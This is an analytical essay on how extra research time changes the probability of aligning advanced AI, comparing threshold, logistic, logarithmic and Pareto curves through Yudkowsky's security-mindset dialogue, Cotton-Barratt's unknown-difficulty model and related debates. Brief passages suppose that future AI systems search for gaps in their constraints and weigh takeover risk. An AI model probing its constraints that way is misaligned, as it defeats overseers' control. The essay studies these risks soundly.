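# How Added Research Time Changes the Chance of Aligning Advanced AI: Threshold, Logistic, Logarithmic and Diminishing-Returns Curves

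## What the curve shows and how to read its slope

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Nobody knows how much research that takes, which is partly why researchers disagree about how fast to develop advanced AI. Some want governments or companies to slow development so that alignment research has more time. Others argue that the extra time would help too little to justify the delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares the choice to a heart patient's decision about when to have a risky operation. Waiting may bring a more skilful surgeon, but the disease continues in the meantime, so the best time to operate depends heavily on how fast surgeons improve.

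A success curve plots the probability that researchers solve alignment well enough before launch against the amount of research they do by then. Launch is when someone deploys a system that could cause irreversible catastrophe if misaligned. Anyone who takes a side in this dispute relies on such a curve, usually without drawing it. The marginal year is one additional year of research before launch, and its value is the number of percentage points the curve rises over that year. If a launch in 2035 would have a 40% chance of success and a launch in 2036 a 43% chance, the marginal year is worth 3 points.

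Assuming a single launch is a simplification, because developers may release many systems of slowly growing power, with no one day on which the danger begins. Bostrom concedes this but keeps the single launch because it makes the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the reasoning to carry over to messier cases.

### The two axes

"Success" on the vertical axis can mean several things, and each definition gives a different curve. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) model how funders should spread their money over the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI). They let the user define success, for example as the absence of an existential catastrophe, an AI that shares human values, or the prevention of vast suffering caused by AI. The curve that matters for delay shows the probability that alignment is good enough at launch, which differs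 from the probability that somebody knows how to align AI. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives an offhand estimate of a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes extinction even if alignment is easy, because people could still get it wrong. If that is right, the curve for success at launch levels off near 90% however much research people do.

The horizontal axis causes more confusion because it can measure calendar years, researcher-years (one person's work for one year) or money. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (Dickens, 2021) uses money. It assumes that some unknown sum would make AGI safe, so the chance of success is the chance that funders have spent at least that sum when AGI arrives. The model also assumes that funders can turn money into research instantly and at any scale, which Dickens lists as unrealistic. When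 a reader asked what would change if people were the scarce resource, Dickens pointed out that labour, unlike capital, can't be saved for later.

Cook and Corlouer's model has more steps between spending and the outcome. Spending buys research and influence over AI developers, which together make up what they call preparedness, and the probability of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. Extra spending within one year has diminishing returns. As research accumulates, further research can become cheaper if earlier work opens up problems that many people can work on in parallel, or more expensive if progress comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. In the second case, ten times as many researchers will get less done in one year than the original number would in ten, so a curve over researcher-years will overstate the benefit of rapid hiring and understate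 the benefit of a delay.

A curve that bends when plotted against total research can be straight when plotted against calendar time. Suppose that each doubling of total research adds 10 points, and that the field has done 10,000 researcher-years so far. If 1,000 people keep working, the next year adds about 1.4 points and the eleventh year from now adds about 0.7, because each year is a smaller part of the total. If the field instead grows so fast that the total doubles every three years, each calendar year adds 3.3 points. Someone who says that alignment research has diminishing returns could then be describing the same field as someone who says that every year is worth as much as the last.

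Researcher-years are also an imperfect measure of how hard a problem is. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) compares alignment with famous problems by the effort they took, using rough estimates from a language model. It puts steam-engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and P versus NP, an unsolved question about which problems computers can solve quickly, at a total of 6,000 to 60,000. The ranges overlap, but the two problems aren't generally considered equally hard, because few people are able to work on P versus NP and hiring more would not obviously help. The essay concludes that beyond a certain point, difficulty depends on whether someone finds a new way of thinking rather than on the amount of work.

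### Why the slope matters more than the height

Three hypothetical people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have different curves. Ana thinks a launch today would have a 10% chance of success and that each further year of research would add 6 percentage points. Ben thinks the chance is already 70% and that a year would add half a point. Chloe puts it at 10%, like Ana, but thinks a year would add only a tenth of a point. Ana and Chloe agree that a launch today would probably end in disaster, but only Ana has much reason to ask for one more year. Chloe may want nobody to launch at all, or a different kind of research, but on her curve a short delay barely changes the chance of success.

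A high estimate of the danger does not by itself show that delay is better. Haggstrom points out in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom's model, which counts the life expectancy of people now alive, sometimes recommends an immediate launch even when the chance of doom is 95%. This is largely because Bostrom leaves out future generations, which Haggstrom finds uncharacteristic of him. The slope also contributes, because when safety improves slowly, waiting reduces the risk only a little.

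Very fast progress also favours an early launch in Bostrom's model, because a brief wait captures most of the gain and the curve then flattens. The slope on the first day of a delay is therefore a poor guide to the value of a long delay, which depends on the slope over its whole length.

The slope alone gives the benefit of waiting a year, but the height of the curve also matters when waiting carries a risk of its own. If there is a 1% chance each year that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ends everything before the launch, the risk from waiting a year takes 0.1 percentage points off Chloe's 10% chance and 0.7 off Ben's 70% chance. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) therefore compares the background risk with the relative gain in safety, which is the slope divided by the height.

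### The curve as a set of beliefs about difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014) explains where such a slope could come from. He assumes that a problem has a difficulty D, and that people solve it completely once they have spent D resources and not at all before then. In hindsight, the graph of success against resources is a step, but beforehand it is a smooth curve because nobody knows D in advance.

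If t is the number of years of research before launch, and D is the number of years that alignment requires at the same pace of work, then

P(t) = Pr(D ≤ t).

The probability of success after t years is the probability that alignment needs at most t years of research. A success curve is therefore a cumulative distribution of beliefs about difficulty. For example, someone might give a 20% chance that alignment needs at most 5 years, 30% that it needs between 5 and 15, 30% that it needs between 15 and 50, and 20% that it needs longer or is impossible. Their curve passes through 20% at year 5, 50% at year 15 and 80% at year 50. Its average slope is 3 percentage points a year between years 5 and 15, and less than 1 point a year between years 15 and 50.

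The value of a marginal year is therefore the probability that D falls within that year. The year is unnecessary if alignment is easier than that and not enough if it is harder. When the pace of research varies, the slope per calendar year is the probability that the next unit of research is the one that suffices, multiplied by the number of units researchers complete in a year. A pause that also scatters the researchers can reduce the number of units they complete without changing that probability.

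People in the field already treat the difficulty of alignment as a probability distribution. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a well-known scale that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible, and invited people to spread their probability along it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by his colleague Evan Hubinger, still considers an Apollo-sized problem very possible, is somewhat sceptical of P versus NP, and keeps substantial probability on alignment being hard. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* describes a research programme meant to cover everything from easy to extremely difficult cases, which is roughly how one would plan with a wide distribution. Turning Olah's scale into a success curve would require assigning an amount of research to each label, and nobody has a good way to do that at the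 P versus NP end.

If researchers can recognise a solution and have not yet found one, they know that D is larger than the work already done, so Cotton-Barratt cuts off the left part of the distribution and rescales the rest. This works for a mathematical conjecture, but alignment researchers may not be able to tell before launch whether their methods will hold. Present methods might already suffice without anyone knowing it, which is why Ben's curve can stand at 70% today. Alignment may also have no solution. In such cases, Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating the probability p that the problem can be solved and multiplying the whole curve by it. The curve then levels off at p, and every slope along it shrinks in proportion.

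### Odds and log-odds

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 20% chance is odds of 20:80, or 1:4. Suppose each year of research doubles the odds. Over five years, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, 1:1, 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, and the probability rises from 20% to about 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. The yearly gains are about 13, 17, 17, 13 and 9 percentage points.

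Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base 2, the same sequence becomes −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Every year in the example therefore added one bit, but the middle years added the most percentage points. A project that starts from odds of 1 to 1,000 gains one bit by moving from about 0.1% to about 0.2%. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from this that hard work on a project with bad fundamentals barely improves its chances.

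### Five curves

In the formulas below, t is years of research at a steady pace. "Slope" is the gain per year at t, and the last column gives the belief about D that produces the curve.

| Curve | Formula | Slope | Belief about D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | P = 0 while t < D, then 1 | 0, except for the jump at D | One known value |
| Logistic | P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | k · P · (1 − P) | Bell-shaped around year m |
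| Logarithmic | P = ln(t/x) / ln(y/x), for t between x and y | 1 / (t · ln(y/x)) | Every doubling between x and y equally likely |
| Exponential decline of risk | P = 1 − r · e^(−gt) | g · (1 − P) | Most likely soon, with a long tail |
| Linear | P = P₀ + c · t, up to 100% | c | Every year in a range equally likely |

In the logistic formula, m is the year at which the chance reaches 50%, and each year multiplies the odds by e^k, so the slope is greatest at m. In the logarithmic formula, x is the least research that could plausibly suffice and y the most. Each doubling of research adds the same number of percentage points, a result that Cotton-Barratt derives from near-total ignorance of D. In the exponential formula, r is the risk today, and each year removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. A linear curve has the same slope everywhere until it reaches its limit. McAleese (2022),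 in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses a roughly linear relation, reasoning that uneven progress still has an average rate. But there is no obvious reason why cutting the risk from 2% to 1%, which halves it, should take as long as cutting it from 50% to 49%, which reduces it by only a fiftieth.

The logistic and exponential curves are hard to tell apart when success is already likely. With P close to 1, the logistic slope is about k · (1 − P), so risk falls roughly exponentially. When success is very unlikely, the logistic slope is about k · P, so each year's gain is larger than the last, whereas on the exponential curve the first year always brings the largest gain. Two people using different curves could therefore agree about the value of delay when success is likely but disagree strongly when it is unlikely.

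### What the slope means for rivals

A company or state that is ahead in AI gives up some or all of its lead when it spends an extra year on research. The slope of the curve shows how much that year raises the chance that the launch goes well. If the year adds 6 points, even a leader who cares only about its own survival has reason to spend the lead on research, or to trade it for an agreement under which everyone waits. If the year adds a tenth of a point, the leader gives up its position for almost nothing, and a rival who has drawn the same flat curve will expect it not to wait. Careful work also tends to be slower than careless work. The security expert in Yudkowsky's dialogue estimates that a novel system built to be robust takes at least 50% longer or two years longer than a careless rival's, whichever is less, and calls this a very optimistic lower bound. By that estimate, a developer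 with a shorter lead cannot finish the careful version first unless its rival also slows down.

Rivals may also weigh the same slope differently. Binder observes that a government threatened by nuclear war wants to avoid its own destruction, which is more likely than human extinction, so it will launch advanced AI earlier and at a higher risk than would be best for everyone. In his model, publishing a new safety technique can therefore make the world more dangerous, because it can lower the risk just enough for such a government to launch when humanity would still do better to wait.

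## Thresholds and the logistic curve: Yudkowsky's 2017 argument

Suppose that alignment takes exactly 20 years of research at the present pace, that everyone knows this, and that a company will launch a dangerous system after 12. The chance of success then follows a threshold curve. A treaty that delays the launch by seven years or less leaves the chance of success at zero. An eighth year of delay raises it to 100%, and further years have no effect.

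In practice, uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment smooths the step, as in Cotton-Barratt's argument, and so does uncertainty about how good the research will be by launch. Suppose the quality of the research could be scored, and success required a score of 100. If researchers are heading for about 30, even good luck will leave them short, and a little more work barely changes their chance of success. If they are heading for about 100, luck determines whether they succeed, and a little more work lifts many of the possible outcomes above the threshold. At 170, almost every possible outcome is already above it. Averaging over luck turns the step into an S-shaped curve. This holds whether the uncertainty is about the research or the threshold, because only the difference between the two matters.

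The S-curve rises more gradually when people are more uncertain about how long alignment will take. Someone who is nearly sure it takes about 20 years sees little value in year 13 and a great deal in year 20, while someone with the same best guess but much more uncertainty sees some value in both.

### The merchant drones

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that took up AI alignment well before most of the field existed. His 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, between an investor named Amber and a computer security expert named Coral, is about the flat left end of the logistic curve. Amber has backed a company with $100 million to build drones that fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods and using machine learning to work out prices. Mr Topaz, who runs the company, plans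 to think about security once he has a prototype and a small pilot market. When Amber worried that someone might trick the drones into giving out money, he told her that of course nobody was going to program them to do that.

Coral decides from this one answer that the project is hopeless, because Topaz is imagining his system working as he intends instead of looking for ways it might not. Many good programmers have what she calls ordinary paranoia, meaning they think of attacks and guard against them. Far fewer have the security mindset, which lets them spot a shaky assumption in the argument for a system's safety before anyone else sees a reason to worry. Coral thinks a project like this needs someone with that mindset among its founders, because an outside adviser who has to win an argument over every decision won't be enough.

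Coral's reasons would apply to many things besides drones. The system is new, so its builders can't copy established practice. It also faces what she calls optimization pressure, which means that something is searching a huge number of possible situations for ones that serve its purpose. Thieves do this to a drone that carries money, and they only need to find one odd sequence of events in which it hands over the cash. Ordinary testing covers the situations that come up by themselves, so a system can pass every test and still fail under a determined search. Coral adds that the pressure may come from inside the system. This is the worrying case for AI, because a system that looks for ways to reach a goal may find some that its designers never considered.

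Coral mainly advises anyone building something so new to work out what to do after the first try fails. That advice is no use to people who launch an AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

Amber says that even raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot to the countries that need the drones. Coral answers that hard work doesn't add ten points to a project like this, because the distances are "measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points". She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. With great tact and a few good tips, she might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which would raise his chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. If a project had a 15% chance, she would look hard for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%. Multiplying that project's odds by five would take it from 15% to about 47%, a gain some 80,000 times as large as Topaz's.

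At the bottom of the curve, rushing barely lowers the chance of success, just as tact barely raises it. Coral estimates that if Topaz rushed to beat a competitor, his chance of a secure system might fall by a factor of ten, but it would round to 0.0% both before and after.

Yudkowsky doesn't derive the logistic shape in the dialogue, where Coral only says that there is often such a curve. But her account of security suggests why gains would multiply. Everything an attacker can reach has to be robust, and so does everything connected to it, which is why she objects whenever Amber talks about "adding" security. Suppose a system has 20 parts, each with an independent 50% chance of being sound, and fails if any part is unsound. The chance that all 20 are sound is about one in a million. Making one part certain to be sound doubles that chance, and so does each later repair. After ten repairs the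 chance is still only 0.1%, but the twentieth raises it by 50 percentage points. The example only matches the lower part of the logistic curve, because its gains keep growing until the last repair, while gains on the logistic curve shrink after the midpoint.

Coral thinks careful projects take longer than careless ones, but her curve isn't mainly about time. Two more years would do little for Topaz, because he doesn't know what he would need to do with them. Applying the dialogue to a pause in AI development therefore means asking who would use the extra time and whether they would work differently than they do now.

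Readers of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* disputed how high the bar is. One who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy pointed out that banks lose money to fraud every year and spend far less on security than the experts would like, but stay in business because the losses are a tiny share of their costs. That seems a fair description of banking, and Coral herself thinks it reasonable to ship a product and fix the bugs later if its failure wouldn't destroy anything important. But the comparison doesn't apply to a system whose first serious failure would be irreversible.

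Another reader described a case that fits Coral's view less well. A medical-equipment company with little security expertise put one of its own managers in charge of security, let him hire consultants, and paid for training and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge the consultants' work and recruit good people himself. This is a single anecdote, and the same reader knew of another company whose security staff gave up and left because they lacked influence. But Coral treats this kind of change as close to impossible, and the medical-equipment company managed it by spending several years on it.

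### Measuring progress in bits

By April 2022 Yudkowsky thought that humanity itself was in Topaz's position. According to Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky argued that month that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. He also argued that the right thing to do is maximise the log-odds of survival, and that the way to do that is to adopt a mindset he calls "dying with dignity". He published this on 1 April under a joking title, but meant the argument seriously.

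A project that doubles humanity's odds of survival earns one bit of dignity in this sense, however low the odds were. Bits are useful to a pessimist because they distinguish between projects whose effects are all too small to show up in rounded percentages. A project that doubles the odds earns about twice as many bits as one that multiplies them by 1.4. Yudkowsky also wrote that he had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, since effort matters most where the curve is steep.

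Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who rejected most of Yudkowsky's factual claims, liked the unit because it lets optimists and pessimists discuss the same piece of research. He imagined a breakthrough on a problem that both men considered very important. It might lower Christiano's estimate of the risk of doom from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano's estimated odds of survival would rise from 4:1 to 9:1 and Yudkowsky's from 1:99 to 1:49, so both changes are worth about one bit, although the first is ten percentage points and the second is one.

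A combination lock works the same way. Learning the first digit makes a guess ten times as likely to be correct, whether the lock has three dials or ten, so two people can agree on how much they have just learned and still disagree about whether they will ever open the lock.

Maximising expected log-odds can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one plan has an equal chance of leading to a 0.1% or a 1% probability of survival, and another leads to 0.5% for certain. The first plan is better because its average probability is 0.55%. But the average of its log-odds corresponds to a probability of only about 0.32%, so someone maximising expected log-odds would choose the second plan and accept a higher risk of extinction. When a reader raised this, Yudkowsky compared the measure to a gambler's habit of betting a fixed fraction of his money, which makes sense as long as the gambler expects many more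 bets of the same kind. Yudkowsky agreed that only the total probability counts in the long run, and he recommended bits as a guide for people who are still at the bottom of the curve.

### Why a unit of research might add a constant number of bits

So far the logistic curve rests on Coral's assertion and some suggestive examples. Thomas Kwa, another researcher, gave a short derivation in reply to Christiano in 2022. He assumed that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research, Q, is above a fixed threshold T. Nobody can predict Q exactly, and Kwa gave it a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with somewhat fatter tails than the familiar normal curve. Its centre is μ and its width is s. More research moves the centre to the right and leaves the width alone. The chance of success is then

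P = Pr(Q > T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(μ − T)/s)),

and the odds of success are

P / (1 − P) = e^((μ − T)/s).

The log-odds are (μ − T)/s. If a unit of research raises μ by a, the log-odds rise by a/s, whatever the value of T.

If the logistic curve has a width of 10 points on the quality scale, about 7 extra points of quality double the odds of success. Suppose three people all expect the field to reach a score of 54 by launch. One thinks success takes a score of 8, and so gives it a 99% chance. Another puts the threshold at 54 and the chance at 50%, and the third puts the threshold at 100 and the chance at 1%. All three can agree that a particular result adds 7 points and doubles the odds, but they will disagree about how much that raises the chance of success.

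The slope of the curve is P(1 − P)/s per point of quality. P(1 − P) is 0.25 at a 50% chance and 0.0099 at 1% or 99%, so a very small improvement raises the chance about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%.

| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1:99 | 2:99 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 2:1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 99:1 | 198:1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

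The slopes at 1% and 99% are equal, but a doubling adds more for the person at 1%, because they are moving towards the steep part of the curve and the person at 99% is moving away from it. For the same reason, a long delay from a low starting point adds more than you would expect from extrapolating the first year's gain.

Kwa's result depends on the distribution he chose. If quality has a logistic distribution, one standard deviation of extra quality multiplies the odds by about 6, whatever the starting odds. If it has a normal distribution, the same improvement multiplies them by nearly 90 for someone starting at one in a million, by 10 for someone starting at 1%, and by 5 for someone starting at even odds. With a normal distribution, someone starting at one in a million still gains hardly any percentage points from one such step, but needs far fewer steps to leave the flat part of the curve.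 Nobody has data that would favour either distribution for alignment research, and the logistic one makes the algebra simpler.

He also assumed that each unit of research raises quality by the same amount. If later units raise it by less, each calendar year adds fewer bits than the one before, and the S-curve stretches to the right.

The chance of success also depends on the curve's width. If the field is heading for a score 20 points short of the threshold, its chance is about 12% with a width of 10 and 27% with a width of 20. People who expect the field to fall short should therefore want research with unpredictable results, including long shots, even if it doesn't raise the average score. People who expect it to clear the threshold should want research with more predictable results.

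### Where on the curve are we?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accepted the logistic curve in 2023 but denied that humanity was stuck at the bottom of it. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the alignment field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. By the formula above, doubling the odds from 10% raises the chance by about 8 percentage points, eight times the gain from 1%.

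Karnofsky thought that AI of roughly human ability might be easy to align. A model that has learned mostly from human text could pick up the idea of doing what its supervisor hopes for, and a little further training might be enough to make it act on that idea. Companies could also train some AIs to argue that others are dangerous, and could attack their own models to find faults. Once they had many well-behaved systems, they could use them to help align the next ones. He admitted that it was easy to think of ways each step might fail, and that the problem might instead be fiendishly hard. His case also relied on models learning mainly by imitating text, with little training that rewards results. He expected that to change, and developers have used much more of this training since 2024, which weakens this part of his argument.

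Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree about the threshold itself as well as how far humanity is from it. Karnofsky observed that successful undertakings usually look like a mess from close up, and that a mosquito net with holes in it can still keep someone from getting malaria. If safety measures work like that, the 20-part example is wrong, because 15 sound parts would give most of the protection of 20. Coral would presumably answer that a mosquito doesn't study the net. A hole matters far more when something intelligent is looking for it, so the dispute depends on how hard future AI systems will search for gaps in their constraints, and how good they will be at finding them. People who place alignment at the easy end of Chris Olah's difficulty scale tend to expect little such searching, at least from the first systems that matter.

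Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's first two claims for the sake of argument, including the aim of maximising log-odds, and rejects only the third. He finds "dying with dignity" demotivating and depressing, and doubts that it would help him maximise anything. The alternative in his title, to "play to your outs", comes from card games, where an out is a card still in the deck that would turn a losing position into a winning one. A player who plays to his outs acts as if that card will come, since his choices make no difference if it doesn't.

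Applying this to alignment seems to recommend what Coral warns against. When Amber starts to lose hope, she proposes assuming that everything Coral has told her is false, because she can only win if it is. Coral can just about imagine somebody doing this once in a lifetime, but she calls doing it more than once "sheer madness", because the improbabilities build up fast. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real.

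But people can give weight to the hopeful cases without pretending anything. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 argument objected that if he might be wrong about humanity's position, the worlds where humanity is closer to the middle of the curve should count for more, because effort achieves more there. Suppose a pessimist gives 90% to a world where the chance of success is 0.01%, and 10% to a world where it is 50%. Doubling the odds in both worlds raises the overall chance by about 1.7 percentage points, and more than 99% of that gain comes from the hopeful world. If the pessimist were certain of the gloomy world, the doubling would add 0.01 percentage points. The pessimist can still believe that failure is very likely, but should choose projects mainly by how much they would help if the gloomy view is wrong.

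I find this objection the most damaging to any claim that one more year is worthless, because it assumes so little. Only someone who puts the chance of a moderately hard problem well below 10% can treat the marginal year as negligible. This is hard to see in log-odds, where doubling the odds counts as one bit in both worlds. Yudkowsky replied that a surprise is more likely to make things harder than easier, as it usually does in rocketry. He also thought that the people best placed to use a lucky break would be those who had prepared for the world as it appeared to be. That is a good reason to lower the 10%, but not to zero.

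### Long delays

On Yudkowsky's view of the odds, a short pause would do little to improve them. In March 2023, he declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, because he thought its demands were too modest. He wrote in *Time* that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take 30 years.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out the fuller case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare alignment to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where small errors destroy whole projects, and they think present methods are closer to alchemy than to engineering. They ask governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, with no fixed end date, and to monitor the large collections of chips needed to build it. They don't expect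 the same researchers to solve alignment just by having more years. One route they suggest is to make people more intelligent first, so that those who later work on the problem can tell a sound plan from a hopeful one. In the 2017 dialogue, this would correspond to replacing Topaz instead of giving him more time.

On a logistic curve, a long halt can be worthwhile even from a terrible starting point, provided that research keeps adding bits. Suppose the odds start at Topaz's one in a million, which Yudkowsky never offered as an estimate for humanity, and double with each year of research. The chance of success is then 0.1% after ten years, 3% after fifteen, 51% after twenty and 97% after twenty-five. If each year adds only half a bit, the same increase takes twice as long. Even with yearly doubling, a one-year pause raises the chance only from one in a million to two in a million, so someone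 with these beliefs has little reason to want one unless it makes a much longer halt more likely.

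## Problems of unknown difficulty and logarithmic returns: Cotton-Barratt's model

You can only read a slope off the logistic curve if you have a view about where humanity is on it. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project is for people who have no such view. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, proving the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values. Nobody can guess how hard these problems are even to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but we can roughly estimate what it would cost.

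### From ignorance to a probability

The argument again assumes a fixed but unknown difficulty D. Someone with no idea of the scale of D has no reason to count effort in decades rather than months, so the shape of their beliefs shouldn't depend on the unit. Only a power law has this property, with a probability density at D proportional to 1/D^(1+a), where a is positive. The density falls by the same factor between one year and ten as between 100 years and 1,000, and larger values of a make great difficulties less likely.

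On its own this isn't a usable set of beliefs, because the area under a power law is infinite near zero. But R0 units of work without a recognisable solution rule out that part of the curve, up to R0. The chance that D is greater than some larger amount R is the area beyond R divided by the area beyond R0, which comes to (R0/R)^a. Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches R is therefore

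P(R) = 1 − (R0/R)^a.

When a · ln(R/R0) is small, this is close to

P(R) ≈ a · ln(R/R0),

which is the logarithmic curve.

If research has run at a steady pace for nine years, roughly the time from 2017 to 2026, and a = 0.3, the chance of success in the next year is 1 − (9/10)^0.3, or about 3%. The chance of success within the next ten years is 1 − (9/19)^0.3, or about 20%. The yearly gain falls from 3.1 percentage points in the first of those ten years to 1.3 in the last.

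| Further years | Chance of success, a = 0.3 | Logarithmic approximation | Chance of success, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| 5 | 12% | 13% | 36% |
| 10 | 20% | 22% | 53% |
| 20 | 30% | 35% | 69% |
| 50 | 43% | 56% | 85% |

With a = 0.3, each doubling of total research removes about 19% of the remaining chance of failure. The chance of success reaches 20% after another ten years, but 50% only after 82. A bell curve with the same midpoint and a standard deviation of 25 years would put only about 0.2% in the first ten years. This is why Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, who had already proposed the Pareto distribution for AGI, thought that people should put more emphasis on short-term strategies. They wanted to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much progress remained, as MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) explains in announcing their work, rather than when AGI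 itself would arrive.

### Choosing the exponent

The example depends heavily on a, and ignorance alone gives us no way to choose its value. The last column of the table follows from a rule that Sevilla and Erdil (2022) derived in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* for forecasting events such as earthquakes. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. A seismologist who has seen no earthquake in a decade gets a 67% chance of another quiet decade if she counts in decades, and 52% if she counts in years. Sevilla and Erdil's version gives 50% in any unit and corresponds to a Pareto distribution with a = 1. They warn that it gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect success to take a long time, and most people who worry about alignment believe there is.

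Someone who expected a hard problem from the start should also learn less from nine years without a solution. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, by Davidson, uses a formula that allows for this. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/N, then after n years of failure the yearly chance is 1/(N + n/v), where v measures how firmly the person held the original estimate. Davidson was forecasting AGI, and his central estimate was a first-year chance of 1 in 300 with v = 1. Nine years of failure would lower this only to 1 in 309, and the chance of success within the next ten years would be 3%. The yearly chance stays almost constant for decades because a few decades of failure add little to the 300 in the denominator.

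The 2014 post has a simpler method for choosing the exponent, which is to guess the largest amount of effort the problem could plausibly need and treat every doubling up to that point as equally likely. An a of 0.3 corresponds to an upper limit of 28 times the work done so far, or about 250 years in the example. The same exponent implies a 50% chance that D lies between nine years and ninety. That is fairly confident for somebody who claims not to know the order of magnitude, since the Global Priorities Project post suggests that such a person should put no more than about 30% of the probability in any tenfold range.

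The 30% applies before any work starts, and ruling out success in the first nine years raises the probability of success in each later period. But someone who had given those nine years only a 10% chance of success would still put at most 33% on the next tenfold range. That maximum gives an a of about 0.18 and about a 1.8% chance of success in the next year.

### Fields with many problems

In a 2015 sequel, Cotton-Barratt proposed that in a field with many separate problems, results grow with the logarithm of the resources spent, at least over a reasonable range. He calls this the "law of logarithmic returns", using "law" as loosely as in "Moore's law". It predicts the total results a historian would find in a field afterwards, whereas the Pareto distribution describes what someone should expect from a single problem before the answer is known.

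For example, if a field's problems are all equally useful and take 1, 2, 4, 8 years of work and so on, researchers who start with the easiest will solve three problems in 7 years, six in 63 and nine in 511. Each new problem takes about as much work as all the earlier ones together, so each doubling of total work adds one solution.

The companion essay on the theory gives three conditions for logarithmic returns: the difficulties must spread over several orders of magnitude, harder problems must not be systematically more valuable, and no single discovery may dwarf the rest. Cotton-Barratt also checked whether the result depends on people knowing which problems are easiest. He modelled 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them at once. After 1,000 units of work, they solved problems about a quarter as fast as at 200 units, where exactly logarithmic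 returns would give a fifth. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, their speed fell by a factor of only 1.4, instead of 2, because few problems were left and each got more attention. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He doubts that running out of problems matters much, since real fields usually find new questions as they grow.

Cotton-Barratt's evidence includes trends in drug research and in science more broadly. The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has stayed roughly level while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, so total approvals have risen roughly in a straight line. He concedes that the shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only reason. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher counted first-rate scientific discoveries and found a similar pattern, with discoveries accumulating steadily while resources grew exponentially.

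The other cases are further from research. When manufacturers double their total output of a product, its cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage. This fits the law if learning is proportional to production and each improvement cuts the cost by a percentage. Quality of life also rises roughly with the logarithm of what people consume, presumably because they buy necessities such as clean water before luxuries.

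Cotton-Barratt uses an example from medicine to show how to apply the logarithmic law, assuming it holds. If spending grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months, and a doubling adds about 14 months.

For alignment, this law describes how much researchers learn, not the probability that they have learned enough. Thomas Kwa's derivation from the previous section can connect the two if the quality of research rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of total work. Each doubling then adds a fixed number of bits to the log-odds of success. If a field has a 20% chance of success after nine years and gains one bit per doubling, its chance reaches 33% after 18 years, 50% after 36 and 67% after 72.

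A probability can't rise logarithmically forever, because it can't exceed 100%. AI test scores level off in the same way. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows scores that rise in a nearly straight line as computing power doubles, but a wider view of the same data shows an S-curve. So evidence of logarithmic returns over the observed range doesn't rule out a flat stretch below it.

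### When effort grows

As in the earlier example of a field whose total doubles every three years, growing effort changes the shape of these curves in calendar time. Let cumulative effort be R0 · e^(gt) after t years. The logarithmic approximation becomes

P ≈ a · g · t,

which is a straight line in calendar time, and the exact Pareto formula becomes

P = 1 − e^(−agt).

This has the same form as the exponential decline of risk. The logarithm in the effort and the exponential in its growth cancel out.

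If total research in the nine-year example grows by a ninth every year, which requires about 11% more researchers each year, the next year adds 3.1 percentage points, just as at a steady pace. But the tenth year from now adds 2.3 points instead of 1.3, and the chance of success after ten years is 27% instead of 20%. If the total grew by 25% a year, the next year would add about 6.5 points.

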